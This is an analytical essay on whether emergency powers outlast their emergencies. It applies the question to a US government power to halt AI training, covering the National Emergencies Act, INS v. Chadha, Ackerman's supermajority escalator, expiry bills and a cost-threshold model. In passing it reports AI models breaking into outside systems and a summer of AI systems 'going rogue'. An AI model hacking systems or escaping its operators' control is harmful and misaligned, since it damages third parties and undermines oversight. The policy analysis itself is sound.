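Lasting changes are not always losses. In a later exchange, *Emergencies and political change*, Posner and Vermeule argue that upheaval can free a country from a bad status quo. One of the papers that Hall and Yonk introduce treats continuing federal support for COVID-19 vaccines as a possible ratchet, but someone who values the vaccines would count that support as a benefit.

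Posner and Vermeule seem right that nobody has demonstrated a general ratchet. Their objection about mechanisms is weaker when applied to particular powers, because an agency, a statute and a group of beneficiaries are often enough to keep a power in place. A legislature therefore has to ask how easily officials could keep the specific power it is about to grant.

### What the record of emergencies shows

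American presidents have found it easy to keep declared emergencies in force. In 1973 a Senate committee discovered four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts on the History Channel's website. Truman's Korean War emergency had provided the legal basis for the embargo on Cuba that began under Kennedy. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four.

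Emergencies then accumulated again. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table dated 24 June 2026, lists 91 declarations since the Act. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year. Twelve of those 47 were at least twenty years old, and the oldest, on Iran, dated from November 1979. The table records a formal end to 33 others, but Congress ended only one of these by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency. The status of several others is unclear, which helps explain why counts of active emergencies differ. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48, while other counts go up to 54.

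Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists eleven in little more than the first year of Trump's second term.

These numbers are weaker evidence of a ratchet than they look, because most of the emergencies support sanctions, and a president may renew sanctions on Iran because the dispute with Iran continues. They are little help in predicting whether officials would keep a power to halt AI training. But they show that annual renewal is a poor safeguard when the same person holds the power and renews it.

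In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) checked whether governments across countries followed their constitutions in 853 declared emergencies. They classified 115 of these, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration.

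During the pandemic, by contrast, Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions were both associated with a higher risk. This may be because a government acting in a hurry is more likely to break a rule when the rules are detailed. However, their earlier study, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), suggests that constitutional constraints influenced even governments that had taken power in military coups.

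These studies measure whether governments broke the law, not whether they kept their powers afterwards. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) comes closer to measuring the ratchet effect. It used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Some of that gap may exist because countries in serious trouble tend both to declare emergencies and to become less democratic. The lasting damage from an AI stop order could also be much smaller, because it restricts one company or a few, whereas a state of emergency can suspend the rights of a whole population.

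### Supermajorities, expiry and *INS v. Chadha*

The Roman Republic limited dictators to six months in office, with no renewal, and the consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself. Ackerman reports that about ninety men held the office over three centuries and that none broke the time limit. He thinks the Roman system would not work today, but he also wants to keep officials from prolonging their own powers.

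He proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" instead. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Opposition parties would control the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all the government's documents.

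Under this scheme, the power ends unless more and more of the government's opponents agree to continue it. An executive who knows he will soon need their votes also has a reason to use the power with restraint. A six-month halt to AI training would eventually need the support of 70 per cent of legislators, or 305 members of a 435-seat House of Representatives.

The escalator may suit terrorism better than AI. Ackerman designed it for the panic after an attack, and that panic normally fades. If AI progress were accelerating, the danger might grow while the required majority rose, and a minority could end the halt when it was most needed. The best answer to this objection is that Congress would have had several months to replace the emergency order with an ordinary law, but that answer is weaker if the president would veto the law.

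Congress once had a simpler check, the power to end an emergency without the president's signature. It lost that power because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his visa, but the House of Representatives used a statutory veto to overrule them. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

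Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply with the ruling. Since then, a president has been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency and keep the emergency going with the support of only 146 of 435 representatives or 34 of 100 senators. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, as The Preamble recounts, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

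Under *Chadha*, Congress can still make emergencies expire unless it approves them, because approval can take the form of an ordinary law. In 1975 legislators rejected an amendment that would have required congressional approval for any emergency to last more than thirty days. A later bill revived the idea. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* explains that emergencies would expire after 30 days unless a majority of both houses approved them. Representative Chip Roy produced a new version, the U.S. Congress' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), in June. A separate U.S. Congress bill from 2025 would allow 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House for approval, which could take considerably longer than 20 calendar days.

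### How a lasting cost raises the threshold

A simple model shows how much these safeguards could matter. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Suppose a false alarm causes harm C, a missed danger causes harm L, and every use of the power causes lasting harm R, whether or not the danger is real.

If officials act, they always incur R, and they also incur C if the alarm was false. Their expected cost is R + (1 − p)C. If they do nothing, their expected cost is pL. Acting is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than R + (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

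p > (C + R) / (C + L)

Let C be 10 and L be 190, in any unit. The threshold then depends on R:

| Lasting cost (R) | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 90 | 50% |

Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability of danger is 12 per cent. Officials should not use a power whose lasting harm (R) is 30, but they should use it on the same evidence if an expiry date and a legislative vote reduce R to 10. A legislature that wants officials to respond to trend-based warnings therefore has a strong reason to make the power temporary. Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to convince a judge who owes them no deference, which makes sense to someone who thinks R is large and hard to reduce. The FRONTIER Act's time limits on stop orders are an attempt to reduce R.

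The model assumes that a halt always works. If a halt prevented the disaster only half the time, the threshold with R at 30 would rise from 20 to 38 per cent. The model also omits how a government responds to a disaster it failed to prevent. By Higgs's reasoning, that disaster would itself lead to lasting new powers, probably harsher ones. If those powers added 60 to the harm from a missed danger, the threshold would fall from 20 to about 15 per cent. Someone who fears the ratchet effect therefore has some reason to support a small, early intervention.

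Disagreement about L is a harder problem. Someone who thinks an AI disaster would be ten times worse, with L at 1,900, gets a threshold of about 2 per cent even when R is 30. The ratchet then hardly matters, unless a government that kept control of advanced AI could do damage on a similar scale. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, and it covers only two choices, although officials could often order tests first, at a much lower cost than a halt.

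### Whether US actions since June 2026 fit a ratchet

The events since June partly fit Higgs's pattern. Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but the administration kept its informal influence over releases, and a secret review framework, an accord with six companies and a task force followed. The government is more involved in model releases than it was in May, though no statute has given it new power over them.

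But Trump had ordered the review framework ten days before the export-control order, so it was not left over from that emergency. Posner and Vermeule's alternative explanation also fits. Models became better at hacking, some of them broke into outside systems, and a government would probably have paid more attention even without a ratchet. A better test would be whether officials give up the reviews once the danger eases or the reviews prove useless, but six months is too short to tell.

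The history of the Defense Production Act also gives mixed evidence. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers set a dangerous precedent and could become a "backdoor licensing regime". Trump rescinded Biden's order about fifteen months after it was issued, which is the opposite of a ratchet. Yet by June 2026 his administration was asking developers to submit models for review. Higgs would probably attribute that reversal to changing attitudes, but it could equally be a response to stronger models.

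Ackerman's escalator and the expiry bills would not have affected any of the actions taken since June, because nobody declared a national emergency. Informal influence is also especially hard to end, because a request has no expiry date and Congress never votes on it. This makes it risky to set formal thresholds very high. Officials who cannot meet the standard for a temporary order may make an informal request to the company instead, and that arrangement could last longer than the order would have.

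### Public support for a pause

The need for democratic justification does not always raise thresholds. In a September 2026 *Politico* poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults said that AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". Given such public opinion, a president who ordered a halt would have less need to justify the decision, and one who ignored a serious warning might lose political support. In the model, voters who believe that L is enormous will accept action on weaker evidence.

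The poll followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems went rogue, so it is better evidence of how the public reacts to visible failures than of whether people would accept a halt based on a graph. Support for a pause in general also does not show whether people would support an order that took away a product they used. If Congress were divided as the public is, a halt might survive Ackerman's first vote but would fall well short of the 60 per cent it needed two or three months later.
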